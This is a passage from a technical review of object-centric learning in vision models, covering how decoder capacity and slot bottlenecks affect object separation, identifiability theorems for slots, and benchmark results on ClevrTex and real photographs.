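Engelcke and colleagues measured this effect in GENESIS, which describes each component's mask and appearance with separate latent vectors. They trained 90 models, covering five lengths of the appearance vector, two decoders, three datasets (Multi-dSprites, ShapeStacks and ObjectsRoom) and three random starting points. They compared GENESIS's usual broadcast decoder with a stronger convolutional decoder, which was like the one GENESIS already uses for masks and had a matching encoder.

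With the broadcast decoder, the models divided the images into objects at every vector length tested, from 1 to 256 numbers, though somewhat less well at the shortest. With the stronger decoder, they did so only within a narrow range of short vector lengths. With longer vectors, they consistently collapsed to a single component, though they often still reconstructed the images well.

To find out why, Engelcke and colleagues trained each appearance network by itself, so that it had to reconstruct the whole image as one component. GENESIS trains towards a target for the reconstruction error, here 0.5655. The table shows how many training steps each network needed to reach the target, or its final error if it missed the target within 500,000 steps.

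| Vector length | Broadcast, Multi-dSprites | Broadcast, ShapeStacks | Broadcast, ObjectsRoom | Stronger, Multi-dSprites | Stronger, ShapeStacks | Stronger, ObjectsRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5885 | 0.5852 | 0.6064 | 0.6008 | 0.5820 | 0.6082 |
| 8 | 0.5730 | 0.5754 | 0.5767 | 0.5697 | 0.5683 | 0.5733 |
| 16 | 0.5697 | 0.5730 | 0.5715 | 0.5660 | 246,000 steps | 0.5668 |
| 32 | 0.5676 | 0.5709 | 0.5703 | 79,000 steps | 25,000 steps | 61,000 steps |
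| 256 | 0.5674 | 0.5710 | 0.5700 | 8,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 6,000 steps |

The broadcast decoder never reached the target, and lengthening its vector beyond 32 numbers hardly helped. Its structure limited it, so a GENESIS model that uses this decoder benefits from dividing the image at any vector length. With a vector of 256 numbers, the stronger decoder reached the target within 8,000 steps, so the model did not need a second component. The stronger decoder missed the target by a clear margin only with vectors of up to eight numbers, roughly the range in which the full model separated objects.

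On Multi-dSprites, the broadcast decoder's best error was only 0.0019 above the target, while lengthening the vector from 1 to 256 numbers had reduced the error by 0.0211. The speed of learning may therefore matter as much as the final limit, as the example of the two balls suggests.

Both decoders were trained on the same images with the same objective, so the scenes alone don't determine whether GENESIS finds objects. However, the broadcast decoder found them without careful tuning of the vector length.

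### Bottlenecks and textured objects

In *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) made the objects in Multi-dSprites and CLEVR6 harder to reconstruct by repainting them in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, while leaving the backgrounds plain. They compared Slot Attention, which decodes each slot's shape and colours with a single network, with MONet, which produces the masks with an attention network and fills in the colours with a separate autoencoder.

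MONet reconstructed images more accurately than Slot Attention but separated objects much less well. Its attention network grouped pixels of similar colour, even from objects far apart, and its autoencoder filled each mask with a nearly plain colour. Each object was therefore spread over several slots, and a slot could hold fragments of several objects, which Papa and colleagues call hyper-segmentation. MONet's weak decoder did not prevent this because the separate attention network could produce the complicated outlines, so the decoder only had to produce plain colours.

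Papa and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for MONet. Even the best version hyper-segmented, although its reconstructions were now blurred. Slot Attention improved at both separation and reconstruction when they gave it longer slots and a much deeper encoder and decoder, so more decoding power doesn't always harm separation. They recommend using one module for both shape and appearance, but their comparison doesn't isolate this choice because MONet and Slot Attention differ in other ways. For example, MONet produces its masks one after another.

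Lengthening the latent vectors without changing anything else lowered the reconstruction error but did not significantly improve separation. MONet's separation got worse, and Slot Attention's training became unstable with the longest slots. This agrees with the GENESIS results, in which vector length hardly mattered as long as the broadcast decoder was the limiting factor.

Papa and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the object properties that the repainting had not changed. Their accuracy correlated strongly with FG-ARI and much more weakly with reconstruction error. Part of this correlation may reflect the general difference between MONet and Slot Attention, since the analysis pooled both. Still, the model with the lower reconstruction error had the less useful slots.

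### Decoders that can ignore the slots

Singh and colleagues designed SLATE to generate detailed images while still separating objects. SLATE first converts the image into a grid of tokens, each representing a small patch. Its decoder, an autoregressive transformer, predicts the tokens one at a time, left to right and top to bottom, using the slots and all the earlier tokens. This allows the parts of an image to be consistent with each other, so that a shadow, for example, matches the object that casts it.

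SLATE was much better than Slot Attention with its usual decoder at drawing new scenes from slots taken from different images. Its Fréchet inception distance on ClevrTex was 93.8, compared with 195.8 for Slot Attention (lower is better). Singh and colleagues judged separation by looking at the attention maps, which still picked out individual objects. They concluded that a transformer decoder removes the trade-off between detail and separation.

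Singh and colleagues' choice of settings suggests that a bottleneck was still necessary. They built slots that can attend to an image in four ways at once and so store more detail. On cartoon faces, these slots cut the reconstruction error from 391 to 136. But the researchers kept the ordinary slots for CLEVR and ShapeStacks because they found that more expressive slots can combine several simple objects in one slot.

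*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) reports that SLATE began to separate photographs into meaningful groups, but not consistently. The experimenters stopped its training early because its results would otherwise have deteriorated to the level of ordinary Slot Attention.

A likely explanation is that, during training, these decoders receive the true earlier patches instead of their own predictions. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the last patch comes after 195 others, which may provide enough information to predict it without the slots. STEVE, a successor to SLATE for video, uses the same kind of decoder.

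Kakogeorgiou and colleagues measured the problem in a similar decoder that predicts pretrained features. They calculated how strongly the error at each patch affected the slots during training. Patches in the first row and column had a much larger effect than the rest, so most of the image had little influence on what the slots learned to store.

The SPOT model therefore varies the order in which it predicts patches. At each training step, it picks one of nine orders at random. Eight start at a corner and run along the rows or columns, and the ninth spirals out from the centre. A patch that comes last in one order may come first in another, and the decoder must then predict it from the slots alone. On COCO, this change alone raised FG-ARI from 32.3 to 35.6 and mBO from 32.0 to 32.7.

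Varying the order mattered more when combined with self-training, in which a second copy of the model learns to match its slots' attention masks to the first copy's decoder masks. With a fixed order, the second copy's attention masks improved, but its decoder masks reached an FG-ARI of only 22.5, compared with 36.6 with varied orders. The fixed-order decoder apparently made little use of slots that had become better at separating objects.

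### Decoders that produce different groups

DINOSAUR, the model introduced in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, reconstructs pretrained features with either of two decoders. One is a small MLP that processes each slot and each patch separately, much like a broadcast decoder. The other is an autoregressive transformer.

| Dataset | Decoder | Reconstruction error | mBO, objects | mBO, classes |
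|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | MLP | 0.24 | 35.0 | Not reported |
| MOVi-C | Transformer | 0.14 | 42.4 | Not reported |
| Pascal | MLP | 0.33 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Pascal | Transformer | 0.17 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| COCO | MLP | 0.31 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| COCO | Transformer | 0.16 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer decoder had lower reconstruction error and higher mBO throughout, but its FG-ARI on MOVi-C was 55.7, compared with 66.0 for the MLP decoder. The transformer's masks were tighter and separated the background more cleanly, but it split objects across spare slots. On photographs, it tended to put objects of the same kind in one slot, which explains the large gain in the class score. The MLP decoder was better at keeping similar objects apart.

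*MUFASA* (2026) found that a weaker MLP decoder lowered the scores of the decoder's masks much more than those of the slots' attention masks. Some of the difference in scores between two decoders may therefore come from how well they draw masks rather than how well the slots separate objects.

The transformer decoder fails in some setups. In the DINOSAUR experiments, pairing it with an encoder trained from scratch made the model use a single slot for the whole image, but the same encoder worked with the MLP decoder. *CTRL-O* (2025), which introduces a slot model that users can direct with language, reports an mBO of only 10.2 with a transformer decoder and attributes this to a conflict with the loss that links slots to language. A wider MLP decoder reached 28.0.

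Other results favour powerful decoders. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) tested a transformer decoder on YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos. The full ARI was 86.6 and mBO was 62.8 when the decoder had access to features of the current frame, compared with 45.8 and 40.0 when it had only the slots and the patch positions.

Sabri and colleagues argue that slots do not need to store exact positions and outlines if the decoder has access to the frame. To test this, they computed slots from the first frame of a video and kept them fixed for the next 36 frames. The mBO fell by 1.4% with their decoder and by 19.5% with an MLP decoder, which kept placing objects where they had been at the start.

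On MOVi-C, however, Sabri and colleagues' model was better mostly at handling the background. Its full ARI was 84.0, compared with 65.4 for the best earlier model, but its FG-ARI was 66.8, compared with 67.4. They also acknowledge that their method can confuse identical objects. Access to the frame thus seems to help a model locate things more than it helps it tell similar things apart.

These experiments change the decoder's type, or what it can access, along with its capacity. *Slot-RAE* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) varied only the size of its decoder, a diffusion model that learns to remove noise from pretrained features with the slots as a guide. On COCO, mBO was 32.3 for both the smallest decoder (60 million parameters) and the standard one, 32.5 with 470 million parameters and 32.4 with 839 million.

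Chapin and colleagues interpret the last result as a slight drop and suggest that an oversized decoder begins to bypass the slots, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to support this. The largest decoder also reconstructed images less accurately than the standard one, so it may not have been more capable after the same amount of training. Increasing the decoder's size fourteenfold made almost no difference to separation.

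Slot length had a slightly larger effect. Increasing it from 256 to 768 numbers lowered mBO from 32.8 to 32.3 and improved reconstruction, as expected under the bottleneck explanation. The kind of decoder mattered far more. With the same pretrained features, mBO was 33.3 for an autoregressive transformer and 29.1 for the diffusion decoder.

### When the cheapest division follows the objects

A limit on the decoder makes it useful to divide the image but doesn't specify where the divisions should go. Strips or quarters would also reduce the work for each slot. With a broadcast decoder, GENESIS found objects across a 256-fold range of vector lengths, so the content of the scenes must have strongly influenced where it divided them. GENESIS can stop separating objects when it gets a stronger decoder and still reconstruct the images well, but this doesn't show that the objects are only an artefact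 of tuning.

A model with a bottleneck tends to divide a scene in whichever way its decoder can reconstruct most easily, so the division depends on the decoder as well as the scene. DINOSAUR's two decoders were given the same photographs and features, but one tended to separate individual objects and the other tended to group objects of the same kind. Both groupings reflect real regularities, since two horses are separate animals that also look alike. But this dependence on the decoder counts against the view that these models find a scene's natural units, as does IODINE's lower score with a standard decoder.

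A rough model shows when the cheapest division will coincide with the objects. Let $c_i$ be the capacity needed to draw object $i$ and $C$ the capacity available to each slot, and suppose that drawing two objects in one slot costs the sum of their separate costs. Every object then fits in a slot, and no two fit together, if

$$\max_i c_i \;\le\; C \;<\; \min_{i \neq j}\,(c_i + c_j)$$

If every object takes 2 units of capacity to decode, any decoder capacity from 2 to just under 4 will separate them, because it is enough for one object but not two. CLEVR's solids each need about the same capacity, because the generator builds them from the same short list of properties. A broadcast decoder should work over a wider range, since it needs extra capacity to switch between two objects in the same slot.

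A room might have a plain wall and a plain floor, which each take 1 unit of capacity to draw, and a patterned sofa, which takes 6. A slot needs a capacity of at least 6 to draw the whole sofa, but its capacity must be below 2 to prevent it from drawing both the wall and the floor, so no single value works. With three slots of capacity 3, the model could reconstruct the room perfectly by putting the wall and floor in one slot and half the sofa in each of the others. Every slot would then be useful for reconstruction, but none would contain exactly one whole object.

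Engelcke and colleagues raise the same problem. They think a reconstruction bottleneck is enough to separate objects when the parts of a scene are about equally complex, but doubt that it is enough for real rooms, where the walls are often plain and the furniture can be arbitrarily complicated. They suggest adding other cues, such as motion or depth.

Unequal complexity does no harm if the plain region is a single object. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) applies Slot Attention to images of a robot arm at a table. In one example, a single slot covers 122 of the 196 patches, mostly plain tabletop, while smaller slots cover a cube and the marker for its destination. If there had been an equally plain wall behind the table, one slot could probably have covered both almost as easily.

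## Proofs that slots can recover the true objects

Since 2023, several groups have tried to prove when a model must put each object in its own slot. Their proofs treat each image as the output of an imagined renderer. In *Position* (2025), a paper on identifiability theory, this renderer turns hidden properties, such as an object's kind, colour and position, into pixels. In symbols, the renderer $f$ turns the true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into an image $x = f(z_1, \dots, z_K)$, and an encoder turns the image into inferred slots $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_K$.

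The encoder achieves *slot identifiability* if each true slot $z_k$ has its own partner $\hat z_j$ such that

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$$

for some invertible function $h_k$. In an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, one slot must contain everything about the cube and nothing about the sphere. The slot may record the cube's position along diagonal axes instead of horizontal and vertical ones, because one can convert between the two. But if it also records the sphere's colour, it fails the definition, even if the masks are perfect.

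### Why the proofs need assumptions

Accurate reconstruction can't guarantee slot identifiability. As Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, any invertible transformation of a model's latent variables leaves the images unchanged if the decoder reverses it before drawing.

For example, suppose two balls have heights $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. A model could instead store $u = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (a-b)/\sqrt2$. Changing either $u$ or $v$ moves both balls, but $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no number of images could reveal which pair the renderer used.

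Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix every variable into every other without changing their overall distribution. Learning can still succeed in practice, but only with assumptions about both the model and the data. So the independent sampling in CLEVR's script can't by itself explain why models recover the solids.

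### One object per pixel

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* makes assumptions about the renderer instead of the distribution of objects. The first, *compositionality*, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. More precisely, for any pixel $n$ in any scene, the derivative $\partial f_n/\partial z_k$, which measures how the pixel responds to a small change in object $k$, is nonzero for at most one $k$. An object can affect different pixels in different scenes, so it can move.

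A four-pixel strip shows how this rules out mixed slots. Let two objects have brightness $a$ and $b$, and let each cover two pixels, so the image is $(a, a, b, b)$. A model whose two slots store $u = a+b$ and $v = a-b$ must compute the first two pixels as $(u+v)/2$ and the last two as $(u-v)/2$. The reconstruction is exact, but every pixel depends on both slots.

The *compositional contrast* measures such violations:

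$$C = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}\right\| \left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|$$

With one slot per object, one factor in every product is 0, so the contrast is 0. With the mixed slots, each pixel contributes ½ × ½, and the contrast is 1.

Compositionality isn't sufficient, however. Suppose each object has two properties that control one pixel each, so the image is $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2)$. A model with slots $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$ also has a contrast of 0, although each slot contains half of each object. The second assumption, *irreducibility*, excludes objects that come apart in this way. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, it requires

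$$\text{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) < \text{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \text{rank}(J_{S_2})$$

Here $J_S$ is the table of derivatives for the pixels in $S$, and its rank is the number of independent ways small changes to the object can alter those pixels. The object $(a, a)$ passes because each pixel, and the pair together, can change in only one way. The object $(a_1, a_2)$ fails because the pair can change in two ways.

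The theorem covers smooth, invertible renderers that satisfy both conditions. Any model that inverts such a renderer with a compositional decoder, and with no more latent numbers than the renderer, achieves slot identifiability. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one slot draws pixels of two objects. If it stores everything needed to draw those pixels, too little capacity remains for the rest of the scene. In the $(a, a, b, b)$ strip, a slot that drew one pixel of each object would need both $a$ and $b$, but it can hold only one number. If the slot stores less, some pixel must depend on several slots, so the decoder isn't compositional.

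The objects don't have to be independent, so the theorem allows cups to appear mostly on tables. But every combination of properties must be possible.

The paper tests the theorem with 180 networks trained on artificial data that satisfied its assumptions. Networks that achieved both low reconstruction error and low contrast recovered the true slots. Slot Attention, MONet and a simpler autoencoder showed a similar trend on images of flat shapes, although their training did not explicitly reduce the contrast. However, these models used 16 numbers per slot for objects with five properties, which is more than the theorem allows. Their slots contained some information about other objects. The decoders presumably ignored this extra information, in which case segmentation scores would not reveal it.

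### Unseen combinations of objects

A training set rarely includes every combination of objects. For example, a model might be trained on red squares and on blue triangles, but never on both in the same scene. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) assume only that every possible version of each object appears somewhere in training, and that the combinations seen in training form a convex set, meaning one without gaps or dents.

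Their solution starts with an *additive decoder*, which draws a separate picture $\varphi_k$ from each slot and adds the pictures together:

$$\hat f(\hat z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k(\hat z_k)$$

Because the picture of the square doesn't depend on any other slot, a decoder that has learned to draw the square and the triangle separately can also draw them together. But the encoder has never received such an image and may produce the wrong slots. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a *compositional consistency* loss. They shuffle the slots of two training images to make a new combination $z'$, decode it, encode the result with the encoder $\hat g$, and penalise any difference:

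$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat g(\hat f(z')) - z'\big\|^2$$

The model also achieves slot identifiability on every new combination of objects if the renderer is compositional and irreducible, the decoder is additive and is compositional on the training images, and both losses reach 0.

The experiments tested the conditions by changing Slot Attention one step at a time, using images of two flat shapes that never overlapped. One score measures how well the slots predict the true properties, and the other measures how well the model reconstructs images. A perfect score is 1, and every version scored 0.99 on both for familiar combinations.

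| Version of Slot Attention | True properties, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made little difference until the encoder was trained to match it. The standard model's drop in performance suggests that it had not learned fully separate units, since a slot that described only the square should not get worse when the square appears in an unfamiliar pairing.

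Lachapelle and colleagues proved that additive decoders can identify the objects even without the compositionality condition, if the renderer is sufficiently nonlinear. The renderer for the strip $(a, a, b, b)$ is linear, so it doesn't qualify. Its mixed decoder draws the brightness $a$ as $(u+v)/2 = u/2 + v/2$, a sum of separate pictures, so additivity doesn't rule that decoder out. If the second pixel had brightness $a^2$, the mixed decoder would have to draw $(u+v)^2/4$, which contains the product $uv/2$. No sum of separate pictures can produce that product.

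Lachapelle and colleagues measured how well the latent variables predicted each ball's position in images of two moving balls. The score was 92.2 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 53.9 with an unrestricted one, although both decoders reconstructed the images accurately. In another test, the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half of the image even though no training image showed that arrangement.

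### Objects as parts that interact strongly

Real objects affect each other's pixels. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) drops the ban on interaction and instead assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front half of a car can't move without the back half, but the whole car can move without changing the structure of the street around it.

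They define the complexity of an interaction by the derivatives of the renderer. If $a$ and $b$ are properties of different objects, the first three orders allow the following:

| Order | Interaction between objects | Example of a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No pixel depends on both | $a^2$ |
| 1 | Contributions add up | $a^2 + b^2$ |
| 2 | Products of two properties | $a^2 + b^2 + ab$ |

Interaction asymmetry holds if some order $n$ is enough to describe every interaction between objects, but not enough to describe the interaction between the two parts of any object, however one divides it. With $n = 0$, this is equivalent to compositionality and irreducibility. With $n = 1$, it covers the additive renderers of Lachapelle and colleagues. Brady and colleagues proved slot identifiability and generalisation to new combinations for orders up to 2, under some further technical conditions, and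 conjectured that the same holds for higher orders.

The theory suggests penalising both latent capacity and interactions between slots. Brady and colleagues applied these penalties to a general-purpose transformer with neither Slot Attention nor a broadcast decoder. On CLEVR6, they calculated the adjusted Rand index after assigning each pixel to the slot that affected it most. They also measured how much of each pixel's sensitivity to the slots came from that one slot. A score of 100 means that no other slot affected the pixel.

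| Model | Grouping score | Share from one slot |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention with broadcast decoder | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Transformer, no penalties | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, interaction penalty only | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, capacity penalty only | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer, both penalties | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The capacity penalty accounted for most of the effect, in line with the bottleneck experiments. A transformer with these mild preferences grouped CLEVR's pixels almost as well as Slot Attention, which is some evidence for the natural-units reading, although the transformer's latent variables were still divided into slots. Its lower share from one slot isn't entirely a fault, because the transformer drew the reflections of one solid in another, which the broadcast decoder could not do.

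### Testing whether a decoder needs slots

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2026, first released in December 2025), Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues compare learning only an encoder with learning a decoder and inverting it. They prove that the restrictions needed to handle new combinations of objects are simple to state for a decoder. For an encoder, the restrictions depend on the geometry of the possible images, including those missing from the training set.

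They tested this on photorealistic renderings of two animals against a background, withholding some combinations from training, such as a penguin in a desert. An answer counted as correct only if both animals and the background were right. Encoders trained from scratch with labels scored almost 100% on familiar combinations and almost 0% on new ones. An encoder also trained on new combinations generated by its own decoder, as in the consistency loss, reached 83.4%. With a more flexible decoder and no interaction penalty, the score was still 78.5%. Encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did well, so learning a decoder is not the only way to handle new combinations.

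Both of those decoders had slots. In a separate test, Brady and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder that stored the same total amount of information in a single vector. This model was about as accurate as the slot model on new combinations. They then adjusted each model's latent variables, over 750 steps per image, to make the decoder's output match the image. The slot model improved much more. This suggests that slots help a decoder draw new combinations correctly, but the slot model also used transformers instead of convolutional networks, which may explain part of the difference.

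When only the pairing of animals was new, encoders trained from scratch scored between 95.9% and 99.9%. The animals never overlapped in these images, so the setup is close to the order-0 case, in which each pixel depends on one object.

### How well scenes fit the assumptions

Partial occlusion violates compositionality only slightly. If a red cube partly hides a blue sphere, a pixel well inside the cube depends only on the cube, and only pixels along the border depend on both. Occlusion is a bigger problem for an additive decoder, which would add the colour of the sphere's hidden part to the cube's colour. Slot Attention's usual masks solve this, but they make each slot's contribution depend on the others. Wiedemer et al. and Lachapelle et al. both excluded overlapping objects from their main image tests. If an object is completely hidden, the renderer isn't invertible and no model can recover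 the object. CLEVR's visibility check rules this out, but real scenes can include completely hidden objects, such as those in a closed cupboard.

A shadow on CLEVR's grey floor depends on the solid that casts it, so under compositionality it belongs with that solid, and IODINE grouped the two together. A shadow that falls on another solid depends on both solids, and reflections and pixels seen through glass also depend on two objects. An order-2 renderer can describe a reflection whose brightness is the product of one object's colour and another's shininess, but Brady and colleagues acknowledge that complex shadows and reflections may not fit.

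Even simple CLEVR scenes violate the theorems' assumptions in some ways. Small random shifts of the camera and lights affect pixels on every object. The theorems also require properties that vary smoothly, but CLEVR's shapes, sizes, colours and materials come from short lists. When slots are interchangeable, swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged, so the renderer isn't strictly invertible.

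Under irreducibility, parts that are glued together count as one object. Suppose two blocks each have a colour, described by one number, and a position, described by two. If they move separately, each block's pixels can change in three ways and all the pixels together in six, so the blocks are two objects. If they are glued together, they share a position, and the pixels together can change in only four ways. Since 4 is less than 3 + 3, the blocks now count as one object, even if their colours still vary separately. A mug and its handle are one object for the same reason. The number of objects depends on how the blocks can vary across scenes, which a single photograph doesn't show.

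### From the renderer to the world

The first theorem supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a set of images has one description that satisfies compositionality and irreducibility, any other description of the same size that satisfies them must contain the same objects. Different learners that meet the conditions would therefore converge on the same objects, partly because of the scenes themselves.

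But the proof assumes that the renderer is built from such objects, so, like success on CLEVR, it can't be evidence that the world is built from them too. Lachapelle and colleagues also assign latent variables to slots in advance, and leave open whether a model could learn that assignment from data.

The theorems describe models that solve the training problem exactly, but don't guarantee that training will reach such a solution. They also assume that the renderer belongs to the class of functions under study. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists as an open problem the case where no model in the class fits the data. Probably none of the renderers described here can fit photographs with transparent, reflective or fully hidden objects.

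## Failure on textured scenes and real photographs

Karazija and colleagues used ClevrTex to test how much these models depend on CLEVR's plain surfaces. Its generator arranges solids on a backdrop much as CLEVR's does, but gives each solid and the backdrop one of 60 materials based on photographs, such as brick, forest floor, fabric or woven metal. Some materials also change a solid's shape by adding bumps or holes. ClevrTex adds a monkey's head to the cube, sphere and cylinder to provide a more irregular outline.

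There are five variants, which differ in where the texture is:

| Set | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|
| ClevrTex | Random materials | Random material |
| PlainBG | Random materials | Plain grey |
| VarBG | Plain colours, as in CLEVR | Random material |
| GrassBG | Random materials | The same mossy grass in every image |
| OOD | 25 new materials, 4 new shapes | New materials |
| CAMO | One material per image | The same material as the objects |

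OOD (out of distribution) and CAMO (camouflage) served only as test sets for models trained on ClevrTex. The new shapes in OOD are a cone, a ring, a 20-sided solid and a teapot.

### Ten models on ClevrTex

Karazija and colleagues tested ten models, including two types not yet described. GNM places windows on a grid, as SPACE does, but adds a prior for the whole scene. DTI and MarioNette build images from sprites, which *Deep Sprite-based Image Models* (Baltacı, Loiseau and Aubry, 2026) describes as a limited set of prototype pictures that a model learns and combines to reconstruct each image. The table gives the mIoU of seven of the models, and their squared reconstruction error on ClevrTex.

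| Model | CLEVR | ClevrTex | OOD | CAMO | Error, ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR (adapted) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,101 |
| GNM | 59.9 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 | 383 |
| MarioNette | 56.8 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 335 |
| DTI | 48.7 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 27.5 | 438 |
| IODINE | 45.1 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 340 |
| Slot Attention | 36.6 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 254 |
| MONet | 30.7 | 19.8 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 146 |

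All ten models did worse on ClevrTex than on CLEVR. SPAIR, the best on CLEVR, found no objects and reconstructed only the background. Slot Attention's drop from 36.6 to 22.6 is hard to interpret because its score on CLEVR varied so much between runs. The drop in its FG-ARI from 95.9 to 62.4 shows more clearly that it was much worse at telling objects apart on ClevrTex.

Lack of tuning explains some of the low scores. eMORL refines its slots in rounds, as IODINE does. Its developers updated the model after ClevrTex came out, and its mIoU rose from 12.6 to 30.2.

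Models that assign each pixel to a slot, such as IODINE and Slot Attention, mostly divided images into regions of consistent colour. These regions sometimes matched the objects when the materials were simple, but a large pattern could split the background, and a change in lighting could split an object. MarioNette tiled the image with blobs of colour.

GNM segmented the scenes best despite its poor reconstructions, while MONet reconstructed them best and segmented them badly. Karazija and colleagues attribute GNM's segmentation to its compact windows and simple background model, and suggest that leaving out confusing detail may help. For example, giving each brick its own component doesn't improve the reconstruction if the model leaves out the mortar between bricks.

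### Texture on the objects or behind them

The first three variants help to separate two possible causes of failure, textured objects and textured backgrounds. The scores are again mIoU:

| Model | PlainBG | VarBG | GrassBG | ClevrTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 26.5 | 49.8 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
| DTI | 36.0 | 38.8 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| IODINE | 23.8 | 39.9 | 25.8 | 29.2 |
| MONet | 38.7 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
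| Slot Attention | Unreliable | 62.6 | 12.9 | 22.6 |

The published PlainBG results for Slot Attention and SPAIR are identical on all three measures. This is probably a copying error, so neither set of results is usable.

For Slot Attention, texture on the solids seems to be a bigger problem than texture in the background. Its FG-ARI was 89.8 with plain solids on textured backgrounds, but only 43.6 with textured solids on grass. Its mIoU on VarBG was even higher than on CLEVR. One possible reason is that slots can share a plain floor without storing extra information, but each slot that draws part of a textured floor must store information about the texture, so giving the whole background to one slot requires less information in total.

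GNM did twice as well on a grass background as on plain grey, so a busy background doesn't necessarily hurt a model if it is the same in every image. MONet, by contrast, did best with a plain background. Karazija and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs for these variants, so small differences between them mean little.

CAMO tests the two readings more directly, because neither colour nor material can separate the solids. None of the ten models segmented these scenes well. Those that had partly succeeded on ClevrTex tended to put lighter and darker parts of the scene in different components, as one would expect from models that group pixels by appearance.

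Slot Attention nevertheless scored an FG-ARI of 57.5 on CAMO, not far below its 62.4 on ClevrTex. This is only weak evidence that it recognised the solids, because they are usually some distance apart and a model could get a moderate score by dividing the image into compact regions, as the plain blocks did on MOVi-C.

### Later scores on ClevrTex

A larger encoder removed much of the difficulty. In *Invariant Slot Attention*, Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) replaced Slot Attention's four-layer encoder with ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch. They also used learned starting slots, a finer grid of features, and a starting grid of the same resolution for the decoder. Together these changes raised Slot Attention's FG-ARI on ClevrTex from 54.5 to 91.3.

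Their own model, Invariant Slot Attention, gives each slot its own coordinate system. In ordinary Slot Attention, the position codes refer to the whole image, so the same cube produces different inputs on the left and on the right. The invariant version calculates the centre $p_k$ and the spread $s_k$ of each slot's attention, and converts every image position $g$ into a position relative to the slot:

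$$g_k = \frac{g - p_k}{s_k}$$

If a slot's attention is centred at (0.4, 0.2) with a spread of 0.1 in each direction, the position (0.5, 0.2) becomes (1, 0) in the slot's relative coordinates. If the object moves, the centre moves with it, and the same part of the object is still at (1, 0). The decoder also uses these coordinates, so it can draw a cube the same way at any position or apparent size. AIR's windows gave its decoder a similar advantage.

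The table compares FG-ARI scores on ClevrTex and its two test sets:

| Model | Encoder | ClevrTex | OOD | CAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Small | 54.5 | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Invariant Slot Attention | Small | 78.8 | 73.2 | 72.9 |
| BO-QSA | Small | 80.5 | 86.5 | 63.7 |
| Slot Attention | ResNet-34 | 91.3 | 81.4 | 84.9 |
| Invariant Slot Attention | ResNet-34 | 92.9 | 84.4 | 86.2 |
| AST-Seg | Pretrained | 94.8 | 83.1 | 87.3 |

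Relative coordinates improved the small model by 24 points but the large one by less than 2. BO-QSA handled new materials well but did much worse on camouflaged solids. Jia and colleagues attribute the worse result to its simple encoder and decoder, and the ResNet results support that explanation.

AST-Seg, which has the highest score on ClevrTex, uses ImageNet pretraining and a background model trained in advance. Biza and colleagues conclude that ClevrTex requires neither. Pretraining also isn't sufficient, since *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) reports an FG-ARI of 67.4 for its own model, which has a frozen DINO encoder, and 64.9 for DINOSAUR.

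Texture alone therefore no longer prevents a model from telling rendered solids apart. The score of 84.9 on CAMO also supports the natural-units reading more strongly than anything in the original benchmark. The model had trained on scenes whose solids usually differed in material, but it could separate solids that were all made of the same material. It must have relied on other cues, such as shading, outlines and position.

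These are all FG-ARI scores, however, so a slot could still include a large part of the backdrop. ClevrTex also keeps many of CLEVR's regularities, including a single material for each solid. A deep encoder may recognise a patch of brick as easily as a shallow one recognises a patch of red, in which case the model would be finding solids by their material instead of their colour.

### Photographs with the backgrounds removed

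Yang and Yang asked which properties of real objects cause the failure on photographs. They trained more than 200 models from scratch on twelve datasets. Seven have black backgrounds: flat shapes, tetrominoes, CLEVR, MOVi-C, and photographs from YCB (household objects), ScanNet (indoor rooms) and COCO. The other five are CLEVR, MOVi-C and the three photographic sets with their backgrounds restored.

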